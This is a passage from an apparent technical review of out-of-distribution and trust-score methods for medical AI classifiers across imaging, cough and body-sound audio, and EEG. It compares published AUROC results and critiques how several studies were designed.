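Stroke scans from the same public collection, ATLAS, also appear in the OpenMIBOOD brain benchmark, where they seemed much easier to detect. ViM averaged 98.4% there across strokes, tumours and CT scans, so it must have scored at least 95% on strokes. In the later study, ViM did worse than the flow on unseen diagnoses as a group. Strokes may have been harder to detect in that study because Lotfi and colleagues trained on scans from many centres and aligned every brain to a common template, which left fewer differences between the stroke scans and the familiar ones apart from the disease. Differences between hospitals may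 therefore explain much of the high OpenMIBOOD figure. The classifiers also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Subtle changes in the image are hard too

Both studies suggest that scores detect covariate shift more easily than new disease, but this holds only when the image changes greatly. The flow detected added noise and motion perfectly, but scored only 61.6% on scans with reduced resolution and 60.1% on scans of tumour patients in sub-Saharan Africa. In the surgical videos, even the multi-layer Mahalanobis score reached only 65.1% on smoke.

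Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, found the same pattern in everyday photographs. A nearest-neighbour baseline had an AUROC of 74.8% for large covariate shifts, such as blurred photographs or paintings of the same objects, and 54.4% for subtle ones. Their method, which learns from known familiar images and an unlabelled pool of familiar and shifted ones, reached 97.9% on the subtle shifts. A hospital has such a pool in its incoming scans, but in this test half of the pool had shifted. When only 5% had shifted, the method's average AUROC over large and subtle shifts fell from 98.2% to 91.6%.

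The colour of a small foreign object can affect how easy it is to detect. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained skin lesion classifiers on photographs without ink marks or colour charts, then tested 40 detection methods on photographs that contained them. The Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles a lesion, than for black ink. This contradicts the usual assumption that inputs are harder to detect the more they resemble the classifier's training data. The title refers to an experiment in which people counting basketball passes by players in white failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

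To rule out other explanations, the researchers recoloured the charts digitally, and detection generally changed with the colour. They also trained one set of chest X-ray classifiers on normal images and another on images with the heart darkened. The Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better with the first set and dark squares better with the second.

When the object's colour differed from the lesion's, scores that use the network's inner layers lost 7.1 points of AUROC on average, while scores that use its output or last hidden layer lost 1.5. Anthony and colleagues found that colour changes tend to fall along the high-variance directions of the embedding, and a Mahalanobis distance gives those directions less weight. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several scores.

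Inner-layer scores still had a large advantage on some objects. On charts of lesion-like colours, about half of the inner-layer scores reached an AUROC above 90%, while no score in the other group exceeded 77%. But on ink of a different colour, the best score in each group reached only about 75%, even though the researchers reported each method with its best settings. Failing to detect ink matters because the classifier's accuracy fell by 9 points on images with black ink and by 20 on those with purple ink.

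### The task behind the score

Post-hoc scores normally come from the classifier whose predictions are in doubt. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, asked whether a different classifier might detect changes better. Their main classifier recognises which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows: abdomen, brain, thigh bone or chest. Using the same 8,963 images, they trained other networks to recognise the scanner, the type of ultrasound image or the mother's weight group. The labels for these tasks came from data stored with each image, so they needed no extra work from doctors. The researchers trained five models for each combination of the four tasks and eight ways of measuring uncertainty, making 160 models in total.

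With almost every uncertainty method, the scanner classifier was best at detecting changes in image quality, both in images from another site and in images taken in Africa with less advanced machines. The main classifier was best by a wide margin at detecting unfamiliar parts of the body in images from the same source as the training data. When images of unfamiliar anatomy came from the other site, the scanner classifier was slightly better. Wong and colleagues suggest that differences in probes and settings made these images detectable.

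They then used the uncertainty scores to decide which of the main classifier's predictions to withhold. The scanner classifier's scores were generally worse for this, even on images from other sites, which they had been best at detecting as foreign. The main classifier can often still read an image from another machine, so withholding its prediction discards a correct one. The researchers recommend choosing a score by how well it detects changed data when deciding when to retrain a model, and by the accuracy of the remaining predictions when referring doubtful cases to a doctor.

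### Medical foundation models

A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Vision-language models are foundation models that learn from images paired with text, so they can compare an image with a written description of each class. If an eye photograph matches neither "normal" nor "diabetic retinopathy" well, the model can flag it without needing a classifier trained on those two classes.

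Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested this with three kinds of unfamiliar input: new diseases, such as glaucoma; covariate shift, such as an ultra-wide view of the retina in place of a standard one, or a CT scan in place of an X-ray; and everyday photographs. They also tried replacing the plain class names with detailed descriptions that mention, for instance, the lesion's shape and location. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for a score based on the best match between image and text.

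| Model | Text used | New disease | Covariate shift | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR, for eye images | Class names | 53.9 | 42.4 | 76.4 |
| FLAIR, for eye images | Detailed descriptions | 66.7 | 87.7 | 82.4 |
| UniMed-CLIP, for medical images in general | Class names | 53.7 | 75.9 | 62.9 |
| UniMed-CLIP, for medical images in general | Detailed descriptions | 71.1 | 82.5 | 35.1 |
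| QuiltNet, for tissue slides | Class names | 55.9 | 39.8 | 51.9 |
| QuiltNet, for tissue slides | Detailed descriptions | 63.0 | 37.5 | 59.3 |

Scores based only on class names barely detected new diseases. Covariate shift was not reliably easier to detect here, probably because the score depends on meaning. An ultra-wide image of diabetic retinopathy still matches the words "diabetic retinopathy", so a good match doesn't show that the camera is familiar. No method was best for every model and every kind of input, even after the team adapted the models with 50 examples.

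The failures on everyday photographs are surprising because these should be the easiest inputs to reject. With less detailed descriptions, UniMed-CLIP scored only 13.3% on these photographs. Ju and colleagues found that some medical models confidently assigned nearly all such photographs to one class. Meta CLIP, a general-purpose model, detected the photographs with an AUROC of 99%, although it could not do the medical task.

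A separate filter for irrelevant images may therefore be a better choice than the medical model's own confidence, and it might be simple. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that separating retinal photographs from other images may be fairly straightforward because medical images vary little in viewpoint and lighting. It asks whether the task needs deep learning.

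More recent work on tissue slides is more encouraging about foundation models. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, present ZIO, which builds a reference point for each known class from two sources. One is the embedding of the class's written names, $w_c^{\mathrm{text}}$, and the other is the embedding of a single example slide, $w_c^{\mathrm{image}}$. ZIO averages the two, rescales the result to length 1, and gives a new slide with embedding $z$ a trust score equal to its highest cosine similarity with any class:

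$$w_c=\mathrm{norm}\!\left(\tfrac12 w_c^{\mathrm{image}}+\tfrac12 w_c^{\mathrm{text}}\right),\qquad s(x)=\max_c\; z\cdot w_c$$

Using both class names and example slides makes sense because a single slide may not be typical of its class, and a name doesn't show how a particular laboratory's slides look. The team tested ZIO on more than 14,700 slides from five collections, with changes ranging from other organs to closely related and rare diseases. It outperformed text alone, example slides alone and 40 existing detection methods.

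The comparison may have put those 40 methods at a disadvantage. They need a trained classifier, and Kahya and colleagues used a ResNet-18, a network designed for images, which processed each slide's embedding as an image one pixel high. They note that researchers in this field more often use a simple final layer, but they chose the ResNet because most of the methods were designed for it. ZIO also measures how well a slide fits the known classes, not whether a particular hospital's classifier has classified it correctly.

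Anthony and colleagues left foundation models out of their study because the models' large-scale training probably included the study's public images, or similar ones. In such a test, the foundation model meant to flag an image as unlike the hospital classifier's training data may have been trained on that image or similar ones.

### TRUST-LAPSE on photographs and handwriting

Bhaskhar and colleagues also tested TRUST-LAPSE on images, none of them medical. One classifier was trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and the score had to flag house numbers from the SVHN dataset or photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes. Another was trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the score had to flag letters, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

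| Inputs to flag | TRUST-LAPSE | Monte Carlo dropout | Divergence from an even split | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 81.4 | 71.6 | 77.5 | 76.0 |
| Other photographs (CIFAR-100) | 86.6 | 92.5 | 86.0 | 85.2 |
| Other characters and clothing | 97.2 | 97.6 | 89.9 | 89.9 |

The first result is 84.1 in the abstract but 81.4 in the paper's table. The table is probably right, since the text puts TRUST-LAPSE 3.9 points ahead of the best alternative, which scored 77.5. This lead is uncertain, because the alternative's results had a standard deviation of 5.2 points across the five runs.

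Dropout did better than TRUST-LAPSE on CIFAR-100. With each method's threshold set to catch 80% of the unfamiliar photographs, Dropout wrongly flagged 5% of the familiar ones, compared with 24% for TRUST-LAPSE.

Bhaskhar and colleagues object that this test rewards the wrong behaviour. CIFAR-100 contains pickup trucks, which a classifier trained on trucks should be able to handle, so a good score should not flag them. They trained a classifier on only seven of the CIFAR-10 classes, including trucks but not aeroplanes. Dropout separated pickup trucks from the familiar photographs with an AUROC of 94.2%, almost as high as its 95.5% for aeroplanes. TRUST-LAPSE scored 68.8% for pickup trucks and 90.2% for aeroplanes, so it distinguished between a new kind of truck and a new class more clearly than dropout did.

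This is a fair point in its favour, although whether pickup trucks should be flagged depends on whether the classifier labels them as trucks, which the AUROC does not measure. A much simpler score, the divergence from an even split, did just as well. It needs only the class probabilities and reached 69.8% on pickup trucks and 91.3% on aeroplanes.

These results are weak evidence of how TRUST-LAPSE would perform on scans or tissue slides, because rankings from photographs carried over so badly to medical images. OpenMIBOOD does not include TRUST-LAPSE, but it does include methods closely related to its two parts. On near-OOD images, the single-layer Mahalanobis distance averaged 78.6% and the nearest-neighbour score averaged 71.6%. Both were below 64% on the cell images.

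## Testing on audio: spoken words, coughs and body sounds

Bhaskhar and colleagues also tested TRUST-LAPSE on recorded speech. They trained a network on one-second clips of the digits zero to nine from Google Speech Commands, a public collection of spoken words. The score had to accept new recordings of digits from that collection and from a second one, the Free Spoken Digits Dataset, and flag 25 other words, such as "yes", "left" and "bird". The second collection makes the test harder, because a score that flags every clip from a new source would fail.

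### New words or new recordings?

TRUST-LAPSE had an AUROC of 73.9%, compared with 68.0% for the Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance and 62.6% for softmax confidence. It was clearly ahead but would still raise many false alarms. With thresholds set to catch 80% of the new words, TRUST-LAPSE wrongly flagged 43.9% of the digits, and softmax confidence flagged 51.5%.

In the reversed version of this test, the score must also flag the second collection's digits. The table gives the AUROC in per cent. Some figures for the original test are up to half a percentage point below the main results.

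| Score | Original test: accept digits from both collections | Reversed test: accept digits from the training collection only |
|---|---|---|
| TRUST-LAPSE | 73.9 | 50.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance, shared covariance | 67.6 | 49.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 64.4 | 82.1 |
| Softmax confidence | 62.1 | 81.8 |
| Entropy | 61.1 | 82.1 |
| Divergence from an even split | 55.0 | 80.6 |
| ODIN | 46.6 | 67.5 |

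Dropout did much better when the task was to flag the second collection, so it was reacting to the recordings. Bhaskhar and colleagues call such scores insensitive to meaning, but that does not follow from these figures. Suppose a score assigns a mistrust of 0.2 to familiar digits and 0.8 to both new words and digits from the second collection. With equal numbers of each, its AUROC is 75% on the original test and 100% on the reversed one. This score shows the same rise as dropout, yet it finds every new word among the familiar recordings.

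The result for TRUST-LAPSE is also hard to interpret. A perfect mistrust score that gave 0.8 to new words and 0.2 to all digits would get 100% on the original test and 75% on the reversed one, because the new words still need a flag. TRUST-LAPSE got 50.6%. Either it barely separated new words from digits within the training collection, or it gave the second collection's digits less mistrust than the familiar ones. The second explanation would be fairly harmless, but the first would be a concern in hospitals, where the same equipment usually records both new and known diseases.

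The test also assumes that the network's prediction for every digit deserves trust. Bhaskhar and colleagues write that the network performed well on the second collection, but they give no accuracy for it. On digits from the training collection, the network was 85% accurate, so it misclassified about 15% of the familiar clips that the score was supposed to accept.

### Weak networks and poor generalisation

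TRUST-LAPSE could not flag new words when it used the 75% accurate network. That network has only two layers (a fixed set of sound filters and an output layer), so it has little opportunity to learn an embedding that separates words.

In a second experiment, the team trained the same simple network on the much smaller Free Spoken Digits Dataset. It was 97% accurate on new digits from that dataset but only 42% accurate on digits from Google Speech Commands. TRUST-LAPSE gave the Google digits high mistrust scores, so even without labels, an engineer would have had a warning that the 97% accuracy did not carry over.

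This is close to what a hospital needs when it buys a model tested elsewhere. But the evidence is a plot of scores for one network and one pair of datasets, and a score that flags all foreign recordings would have given the same warning. The original test addressed this by requiring the score to accept foreign digits, but it used a different network. The warning also applies to the Google digits as a group. The network got 42% of them right, and the experiment does not show whether the score could distinguish those from the errors.

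### SECURE-AI: false alarms and missed coughs

Solkhan and colleagues studied coughs, which have direct medical use, though their recordings came from the public and not from a clinic. They used a trained cough detector from North Carolina State University without changing its weights. Their main data came from Coswara, a crowd-sourced collection of coughs, breathing and speech recorded on people's own devices. They used half of the collection to fit the scores and the other half, 12,161 recordings, for testing.

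Monte Carlo dropout gave wrong predictions a lower average entropy than correct ones, so keeping only the half of the predictions with the lowest entropy reduced accuracy from 78.2% to 60.4%. Discarding half at random would have left accuracy at about 78%.

Part of this reversal probably comes from the detector's decision threshold. The detector reports a cough only when the probability is above 0.7, which limits the entropy to 0.61. A clip labelled "no cough" can have a probability of 0.5, where entropy reaches its maximum of 0.69. The published precision and recall imply that about four in five wrong predictions were false alarms, while about three-quarters of the correct ones were "no cough". The comparison was therefore largely between reported coughs, whose entropy had to be below 0.61, and "no cough" clips, which had no such limit. It doesn't show whether dropout could separate false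 alarms from real coughs. Dropout probably could not have helped much, since the predictions hardly varied between passes.

The Mahalanobis distance worked better. Solkhan and colleagues computed one mean and one covariance matrix from coughs the detector correctly found in the first half of the data. They then measured how far each test recording lay from this reference.

| Predictions examined | Correct | Wrong | Warning sign | AUROC |
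|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cough" | 1,899 | 1,269 false alarms | Large distance | 86% |
| "No cough" | 8,188 | 805 missed coughs | Small distance | 82% |

The reference contains only confirmed coughs, so the warning sign depends on the predicted label. A reported cough that lies far from the reference coughs may be a false alarm, and a "no cough" that lies close to them may be a missed cough. A rule with one threshold for all predictions would therefore fail. The system needs to check the predicted label first, then flag reported coughs above one distance threshold and "no cough" predictions below another.

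The distance in this study measures how much a sound resembles a cough, not how familiar it is. Ordinary breathing should lie far from the reference, and the detector is right to label it "no cough". The score is in effect a second check on whether a sound is a cough, so it is useful for finding the detector's errors but could not be used to detect that a new kind of sound had started to arrive.

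The study also does not show how much better the distance is than the detector's own confidence, because Solkhan and colleagues give no AUROC for softmax confidence or dropout within the two groups in the table. Confidence had some value too, since keeping only the half of the predictions with the highest calibrated confidence raised accuracy by more than 11 points over the original detector. The distance also uses thousands of labelled Coswara recordings, so a small classifier fitted to the same labelled embeddings would be a fairer comparison, but the study does not include one.

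Rejecting reported coughs with a large distance removes false alarms but also discards some real coughs. At a threshold that keeps 90% of the correctly detected coughs, the system removes 65% of the false alarms, and the share of reported coughs that are real rises from 59.9% to 79.5%. Keeping 98% removes 39% of the false alarms, and keeping 80% removes 81%. The team chose these thresholds using the labelled test data and presents them as illustrations. A working system would need a threshold chosen without these labels, so it may do worse.

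One member of the team listened to a sample of the errors. Of 186 false alarms, 61% were speech, mostly people reciting letters or counting, and 9% were silence. The detector was confident about these, but their distances were large. Of 176 missed coughs, 30% were clear, ordinary coughs. In another 12.5%, the listener heard no cough, which suggests that the detector was right and the label was wrong. If that share is typical, about 100 of the 805 missed coughs are labelling mistakes, which makes the AUROC of 82% less certain.

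### Why the threshold failed on new recordings

Solkhan and colleagues also used the first half of the data to choose the threshold with the best F1, which combines precision (the share of reported coughs that are real) with recall (the share of real coughs that the system reports). That threshold was a distance of 39.5.

| | First half | Test half |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 96.8% | 88.6% |
| Recall | 71.1% | 21.3% |
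| F1 | 82.0% | 34.3% |
| Average distance of correctly detected coughs | 30.8 | 44.7 |

The system rejected most of the real coughs in the test half. The team attributes this to using the same coughs to fit the reference and then choose the threshold. Those coughs were bound to lie close to their own average.

A short calculation suggests that this can account for almost the whole gap. If an embedding has $d$ numbers and the reference has $n$ samples, the average squared Mahalanobis distance is

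$$\text{samples used for fitting: } d\,\frac{n-1}{n},\qquad \text{new samples: about } d\,\frac{n}{n-d}$$

The first expression holds for any data and the second for Gaussian data, even when the new samples come from the same distribution. An average distance of 30.8 on the first half implies that $d$ is about 950. The reference probably contained about 1,900 coughs, since the test half had 1,899. The squared distance of new coughs should then be about twice as large, which gives an average distance of about 44, close to the observed 44.7.

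Solkhan and colleagues conclude that such thresholds do not transfer across distributions, "even between splits of the same dataset". But the two halves came from one collection and had nearly the same proportion of coughs, so this failure is weak evidence of what happens when the data change. The threshold failed because of overfitting, which can be fixed by fitting the reference on one set of coughs and choosing the threshold on another. Shortening the embedding from 950 numbers to 95 would also help, because the average distance would then grow by only about 3% on new coughs. The best temperature was 8.57 on Coswara and 3.62 on ESC-50, a separate collection of environmental sounds, which is better evidence for their conclusion.

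The mistake does not affect the AUROC of 86%, because every recording in that comparison was new to the reference.

### Cough monitors worn on the body

A cough monitor in someone's home also picks up doors, music, television and other people. Chen, Attri and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Cough Detection With Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built two detectors that learned to recognise unfamiliar sounds during training, so their scores are not post-hoc. Their results still show that filtering out unfamiliar sounds can lead to missed coughs. An ordinary detector found every cough in the test set, while the two with filters found 87% and 90%. The ordinary detector's accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 90% as the share of unfamiliar sounds rose to half, and the filtered versions were more accurate once that share reached about 10%. This comparison favours the filters, because the team chose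 their thresholds on the test data.

In a later study from the same laboratory, *Robust Multimodal Cough Detection with Optimized Out-of-Distribution Detection for Wearables*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues used a post-hoc score, ViM, to flag unfamiliar sounds such as background noise. Solkhan and colleagues cite this study as the closest to their own. Chen's team recorded sound and movement from sensors on the chest and used a classifier to separate coughs, speech and other vocal sounds. They tested the system at 16,000 audio readings a second and at 750, a rate that protects the wearer's privacy by making speech unintelligible. In the table, "let through" is the share of unfamiliar sounds accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones.

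| Version | AUROC, 16,000 | Let through, 16,000 | AUROC, 750 | Let through, 750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 75.7% | 87.1% | 73.0% | 90.9% |
| Sound and movement | 84.1% | 78.0% | 76.5% | 90.1% |
| Sound and movement, ViM fitted only to coughs and speech | 86.0% | 88.3% | 86.6% | 75.4% |

Even the version with the best AUROC, about 87%, fails to flag three-quarters of the unfamiliar sounds at this threshold. At the higher audio rate, fitting ViM only to coughs and speech raised both the AUROC and the false positive rate, so a buyer who looked at only one measure could pick the wrong version. The gain from adding movement is uncertain because the combined model was also trained on extra recordings.

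In practice, the team used a stricter threshold, the one that gave the best F1 for coughs. In a representative run at the higher rate, this filter discarded 19% of the real coughs. The system labels a discarded sound "other" and does not refer it to anyone, so those coughs are missing from the patient's count. At the lower rate, the system still reported 60% of sneezes as coughs. Sneezes were part of the training data, so these are in-domain errors, which a detector of unfamiliar sounds is not designed to catch. The test subjects were healthy volunteers in their twenties who coughed on request, and the team says the system still needs testing on people with asthma or chronic lung disease.

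### Heart and lung sounds

There is little evidence on trust scores for heart and lung sounds. Xia, Han and Mascolo (2021) ran the broadest test in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification on Biosignal Classification Tasks under Dataset Shift*. They compared softmax confidence, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, a Bayesian network and an ensemble on three tasks: detecting COVID-19 from coughs, breathing and voice, detecting abnormal lung sounds, and detecting irregular heartbeats from electrical recordings. They damaged the test recordings in five ways, such as adding noise, cutting off loud peaks or blanking out segments, and increased the damage in five steps.

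A useful score should show more uncertainty as accuracy falls. In the COVID-19 task, the average uncertainty of most methods instead fell at every step for one kind of damage, and at the most severe step for another. The noise seems to have pushed predictions towards one label. Most methods called more people negative as random noise increased, and more people positive as television noise increased. A classifier that drifts towards one label can become more confident while making more mistakes.

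The ensemble did relatively well, but Xia and colleagues conclude that all five methods failed to give trustworthy predictions across the three tasks. They didn't test a distance score. They averaged uncertainty over the whole test set, so their experiment comes closer to testing whether a score can reveal a faulty microphone than whether it can identify a single wrong diagnosis.

*Beyond Heart Murmur Detection* (Elola, Aramendi and colleagues, 2022) used an ensemble of 15 networks to grade murmurs in heart sound recordings from mostly young patients in Brazil. Disagreement between the networks could serve as a mistrust score, but the team had removed the patients whose recordings were too poor for the expert to label (less than 8% of the data). A trust score should flag those recordings, so a test on the remaining data would leave out some of the cases where the score matters most.

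Other studies include a trust score but don't focus on testing it. *Intelligent Cardiac Auscultation for Murmur Detection via Parallel-Attentive Models with Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes a murmur detector that uses Monte Carlo dropout to estimate uncertainty. The paper's headline results, a weighted accuracy of 79.8% and an F1 of 65.1%, measure murmur detection and don't show how well the uncertainty estimates identify the detector's mistakes.

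There is more evidence that the models themselves do worse on unfamiliar recordings. *Quality Adaptive Angular Margin Learning for Respiratory Sound Classification* (2026) lists four earlier lung-sound models with scores of 62 to 64 on the ICBHI dataset and 51 to 56 on a second dataset, SPRSound. The score is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a model that labelled every recording normal would get 50. These figures show why lung-sound models need monitoring, but not that any trust score would have given a warning.

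Existing recordings could provide a proper test of whether a trust score separates new equipment and new patients from sounds that a model never learned. In *StethoLM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about heart, lung and cough sounds, and held back four collections to grade its answers under distribution shift. One has lung sounds from 12 channels instead of the usual single point on the chest. Another has heart sounds from adults with valve disease, whereas most of the heart recordings used in training came from children. A third includes sneezes and sniffles, which the training data did not emphasise.

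## Testing on EEG: other hospitals, other patients and recording faults

An EEG channel measures the difference in voltage between an electrode and a reference, which may be one other electrode or the average of all of them. The same brain activity therefore produces different traces with different references. Hospitals also use different sampling rates (the number of readings per second), and manufacturers build different filters into their equipment. Wagh, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Latent Space Robustness and Uncertainty of EEG-ML Models*, list further sources of variation, including the number of electrodes, poor contact with the scalp, eye blinks, jaw clenching, interference from mains electricity, and whether the patient is awake or asleep. Bomatter and Gouk point out that much of the variation in EEGs is between individuals, even where researchers know the average effects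 of age and sex.

A trust score for EEG needs to detect recording faults such as a wrongly connected electrode, but if it reacted to every difference between hospitals, patients and recordings, it would flag almost every new patient.

### The TRUST-LAPSE seizure test

Bhaskhar and colleagues tested whether the score accepted new 60-second clips from Stanford patients aged 20 to 60 and flagged clips from under-20s at the children's hospital and from patients at Temple. The table gives the results for the children's hospital and Temple combined, in per cent.

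| Score | AUROC | FPR80 |
|---|---|---|
| TRUST-LAPSE | 77.1 | 33.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 64.7 | 58.3 |
| Entropy | 39.3 | 74.2 |
| Divergence from an even split | 39.0 | 71.9 |
| Softmax confidence | 35.8 | 75.4 |

TRUST-LAPSE was clearly the best, but it still raised many needless flags. At the threshold that caught 80% of the clips from the other hospitals, it flagged a third of the Stanford adults' clips. For an adult monitored for 24 hours, that would be about 480 one-minute clips. Becker, Vandecasteele and colleagues (2021) report in *Classification with a Deferral Option and Low-Trust Filtering for Automated Seizure Detection* that a neurologist takes one to two hours to read a 24-hour recording. Reviewing the flagged clips would therefore use up much of the time the detector is meant to save.

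Softmax confidence did worse than guessing. In 64% of pairs, it was higher for a clip from another hospital than for one from a Stanford adult. This could reflect the proportion of seizures in each test set rather than the change of hospital. If ordinary clips are easier to classify than seizures, a test set with fewer seizures will have higher average confidence.

The AUROCs in the last three rows of the table should be equal, because softmax confidence, entropy and this divergence rank the outputs of a two-class detector in exactly the same order. But they differ by up to 3.5 points, possibly because of rounding. When many probabilities are extremely close to 1, a computer may store them as the same number in one formula and as different numbers in another. Whatever the cause, a difference of three or four points between two scores in this table may be only weak evidence that one is better.

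TRUST-LAPSE's lead over dropout is much larger, at 12.4 points. Bhaskhar and colleagues write in their abstract that their score outperformed the baselines "by over 10 points" and list the results for images, audio and EEG together. Only the EEG result supports this claim, since the lead over the best alternative was 5.9 points on audio and 3.9 on images. The EEG result is also the hardest to check, because the Stanford and children's hospital recordings contain sensitive patient data and are not public.

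### Is a new hospital a reason to distrust the detector?

In the seizure test, a score does well if it flags clips from another hospital. The detector probably read some of these clips correctly, although Bhaskhar and colleagues do not report its accuracy there. A similar network that Saab and colleagues trained on adults still had an AUROC of about 80 for seizures in children's 60-second clips. It performed worse than on adults but could still tell many seizures from other activity.

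A score that gives clinicians what they need can still do badly on this test. Suppose the detector is right about 95% of the Stanford clips and 80% of the others, and a perfect score flags every wrong prediction and nothing else. That score would get an AUROC of only 57.5%, almost 20 points below TRUST-LAPSE, because it would leave most of the clips from the other hospitals unflagged.

The EEG test also conflicts with the team's own audio test, where the score had to accept spoken digits from a second collection because the network could still classify them. "Seizure" and "no seizure" likewise remain the right labels at Temple.

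The combined AUROC of 77.1 also doesn't show how much each hospital contributed. In a plot of the scores, the children's clips lie closer to the Stanford adults' clips than the Temple clips do. Bhaskhar and colleagues attribute this to the two neighbouring hospitals having similar equipment and differing mainly in their patients' age. The AUROC is therefore probably higher for Temple than for the children's hospital, and the score may be better at detecting new equipment than younger patients.

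They also write that seizure types absent from the training data had higher mistrust scores. This would be valuable if confirmed, but the evidence is a plot of scores, without an AUROC or a detection rate. A new type of seizure also wouldn't necessarily cause an error, since the detector only has to label it a seizure.

### Dropout and the drop in accuracy at another hospital

Wagh and colleagues measured both the score and the loss of accuracy, which makes their results easier to interpret. They trained models on Temple recordings to distinguish normal from abnormal EEGs, then tested them on recordings from adults at a military hospital in Pakistan. They also altered the Temple test recordings to imitate different filters, coarser digital storage, poor electrode contact and general electrical noise.

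For each recording, they ran the model 20 times with dropout switched on and measured how often it gave the same label. The table shows two of their models, a neural network trained on the raw signal and a simpler model that uses the power in seven frequency bands. AUROC here measures how well the model separates normal from abnormal EEGs. All figures are percentages.

| Test recordings | Network: AUROC | Network: agreement | Frequency model: AUROC | Frequency model: agreement |
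|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temple, unaltered | 92 | 99 | 77 | 96 |
| Temple, strong electrode-contact noise | 91 | 99 | 67 | 98 |
| Temple, strong general noise | 86 | 94 | 71 | 83 |
| The other hospital | 72 | 97 | 64 | 85 |

At the other hospital, the network's AUROC fell by 20 points, but the dropout passes still agreed 97% of the time. General noise lowered AUROC far less but reduced agreement more. With electrode noise, the frequency model lost 10 points while its passes agreed slightly more often than before. An engineer watching only agreement would therefore have misjudged which change did the most harm.

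The same thing happened when the network estimated patients' ages. A narrower filter raised the average error from 9.5 to 11.2 years, while the spread between passes fell slightly, from 0.50 to 0.47 years. Even on unaltered recordings, the spread was far too small to reflect the average error.

Wagh and colleagues are more positive about a second measure, which compares the embeddings of original and altered recordings as groups. They draw a graph that links neighbouring embeddings and calculate

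$$q=1-\frac{\text{links within the original group}+\text{links within the altered group}}{\text{all links}}$$

$q$ is about 0.5 if the groups mix freely, because about half of the links then join an original to an altered recording, and 0 if the groups separate completely. Strong general noise reduced $q$ to 0, although the network's AUROC fell only from 92 to 86. Complete separation therefore shows that something has changed, but not that the model has stopped working.

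These averages also don't show whether agreement is lower for wrong predictions than for right ones. *RobustSeiz* (2026), a framework for stress-testing seizure detectors, instead reports dropout agreement separately for seizures, background activity, false alarms and missed seizures.

### How generative scores work

Dropout, softmax confidence and distance scores all depend on what a classifier has learned. Bomatter and Gouk compared such scores with four from a generative model trained on EEG without any diagnoses.

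Their generative model learns to turn random noise into EEG. During training, it receives a mixture of a real segment $X$ and random noise $Z$,

$$X_t=(1-t)Z+tX,$$

and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the segment, $X-Z$. Following these directions in small steps from $t=0$ to $t=1$ turns noise into something that resembles EEG. Following them backwards turns a real EEG segment into noise.

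The simplest score is the likelihood, which measures how probable the segment is under the model. If $z$ is the noise that the model reaches by working backwards from segment $x$, and $v_t$ is the direction it predicts at time $t$, then

$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(z)-\int_0^1 \nabla\cdot v_t(x_t)\,dt$$

As in the normalizing flow for brain scans, the first term is the probability of the noise and the second corrects for stretching. A low total is supposed to be the warning sign.

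In practice, abnormal inputs often get higher likelihoods than normal ones. Bomatter and Gouk found that completely flat segments, such as a disconnected electrode might produce, had the highest likelihood. This happens because the single most probable input need not resemble typical ones. Each of their two-second segments contains 3,800 numbers (19 channels with 200 readings each). If these were independent draws from a standard bell curve, the most probable segment would be all zeros. But the squared values in a typical segment would add up to about 3,800, and a total near zero would almost never occur.

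Typicality corrects for this by treating a likelihood that is too high as suspiciously as one that is too low:

$$s_{\mathrm{typ}}(x)=\left|-\log p(x)-\bar{H}\right|$$

Here $\bar{H}$ is the average of $-\log p$ over familiar validation segments. If that average is 5,000, segments with $-\log p$ of 3,000 and 7,000 both get a mistrust score of 2,000.

An unusual segment can still have an ordinary likelihood if both of the likelihood's terms are unusual but their deviations cancel out. Suppose familiar segments usually have a noise term of −5,000 and a stretching term of +1,000, and a new segment has −7,000 and +3,000. Each pair adds up to −4,000, so typicality would not flag the new segment. Density of States Estimation (DoSE) would reveal the difference because it checks each term separately as well as the likelihood.

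Signal in the Noise (SITN) examines the noise recovered from a segment rather than the segment's likelihood. Segments like those in the training data should turn into noise that matches the bell curve used in training. If the recovered numbers are too widely spread, for example, the segment probably came from a different distribution. Bomatter and Gouk helped to develop SITN, so the comparison includes a method of their own.

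### Which recording faults the scores detected

They trained a classifier and a generative model on recordings from more than 2,300 people at Temple, which experts had labelled normal or abnormal. They then altered the test segments in five ways, most of them at three levels of severity:

- **Sampling rate:** The model expects 100 readings a second but receives 125, 150 or 200. At 200, a rhythm of 10 cycles a second looks like one of 5.
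- **Channel order:** Some or all of the channels are in the wrong positions, so an eye blink may seem to come from the back of the head.
- **Reference:** The recording uses a different reference scheme from the training data.
- **High-pass filter:** An extra filter removes slow activity.
- **Low-pass filter:** An extra filter removes fast activity.

Each altered segment has an unaltered counterpart from the same patient, so a score cannot separate the two groups using differences between patients. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for separating altered from unaltered segments, at a mild and a severe level of each change. Changes of reference have no natural order of severity, so the table shows two of the three reference schemes instead.

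| Change | Softmax confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis | Likelihood | Typicality | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate, 125 | 51.7 | 50.0 | 54.8 | 36.9 | 55.9 | 94.7 |
| Sampling rate, 200 | 38.3 | 45.1 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 81.6 | 98.9 |
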